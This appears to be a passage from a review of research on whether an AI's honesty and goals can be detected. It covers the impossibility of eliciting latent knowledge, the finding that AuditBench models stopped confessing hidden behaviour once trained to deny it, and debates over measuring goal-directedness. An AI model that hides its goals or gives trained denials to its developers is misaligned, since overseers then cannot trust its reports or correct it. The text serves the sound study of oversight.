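*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem remains even if the feedback is always correct. In its example, an AI reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check its answers about the measurements but have no record of whether the sun was shining. One possible AI reports what it believes, while another gives whatever answer its developers would judge to be true. Both give the same answers to every question the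 developers can check correctly and so earn full marks in training, but they may differ about the sunshine.

They prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour can guarantee that the agent is honest. An agent's goals are hidden from its developers too, so the same difficulty arises when they ask what it wants. Training might still produce an honest agent by luck or because honesty is easier to learn, and the theorem does not rule out strategies that look inside the agent. In AuditBench, models often confessed to their hidden behaviour when asked, until Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. Asking can therefore be worthwhile, but a denial is weak evidence if training may have taught the model to give one.

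### Is there an objective answer to find?

All these methods assume that an agent has a goal to find. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can objectively measure whether it does, either from its behaviour or from its internal workings. They think such measurements show only how well a particular model of agents fits the system.

One example is a mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese. According to one behavioural definition, the mouse is directed towards cheese to the extent that we can predict its movements by supposing it is trying to get some. But it could want this piece or any cheese, now or later, to eat or just to own. We can always describe its goal in more detail, and the same path through the maze fits many descriptions. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path serves the goal equally well, so the mouse scores zero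 on this measure however much it wants cheese.

Adding a second mouse makes the problem harder. If the first mouse sees the second walk away from the cheese, the second may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, the first needs to know how the second makes decisions, which may depend on what the second expects the first to do. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculations soon become intractable. An observer faces the same regress with any agent that takes the observer into account.

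Rajcic and Søgaard raise different objections to looking inside an agent for its goals. Two systems can pursue the same goal through quite different mechanisms, so a pattern that reveals the goal in one may be absent from the other. A goal can also depend partly on the environment. A mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese internally. They cite evidence that the brains of real mice track progress through a task, which suggests that an animal needn't represent a specific goal to reach it.

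Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a second program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is limited evidence, because other ways of examining a network might succeed and because sorting data is a rather weak example of having a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure could be due to the program they used, although they think the deeper reason is that networks don't encode goals directly.

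One proposal is to watch how behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents, instead of trying to detect goals. Its proponents concede that people's uses of AI will keep changing, so a simulation may become out of date. An agent that recognises the simulation could also behave differently in it, as with any other test.

The best reply to their argument is that an observer can intervene instead of only watching or measuring. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes such tests to distinguish agents that only appear to have a goal from those with a mechanism that stores information about the goal and keeps it stable. If researchers think they have found such a mechanism, they can alter it and see whether the agent starts to pursue something else. Two agents could both pass this test even if they store their goals in different ways.

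Changing the environment also helps. Letting the CoinRun agent through the wall gave clear evidence against one goal, and the result didn't depend on a definition of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the view that measures of goal-directedness are useful in practice, as long as researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where they fit, so there is less disagreement here than their title suggests. To choose between two specific goals, an observer needs only a situation in which the goals lead to different behaviour, not a universal scale of goal-directedness.

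Their point about detail still applies to such tests, because any finite series of interventions will leave some goals untested. Skalse and colleagues' criterion implies that this is harmless if the remaining goals all lead to the same answer to the observer's question. In a maze with one piece of cheese, it makes no difference whether a mouse wants one piece or all the cheese there is, but it would matter a great deal if the mouse learned to open the larder.
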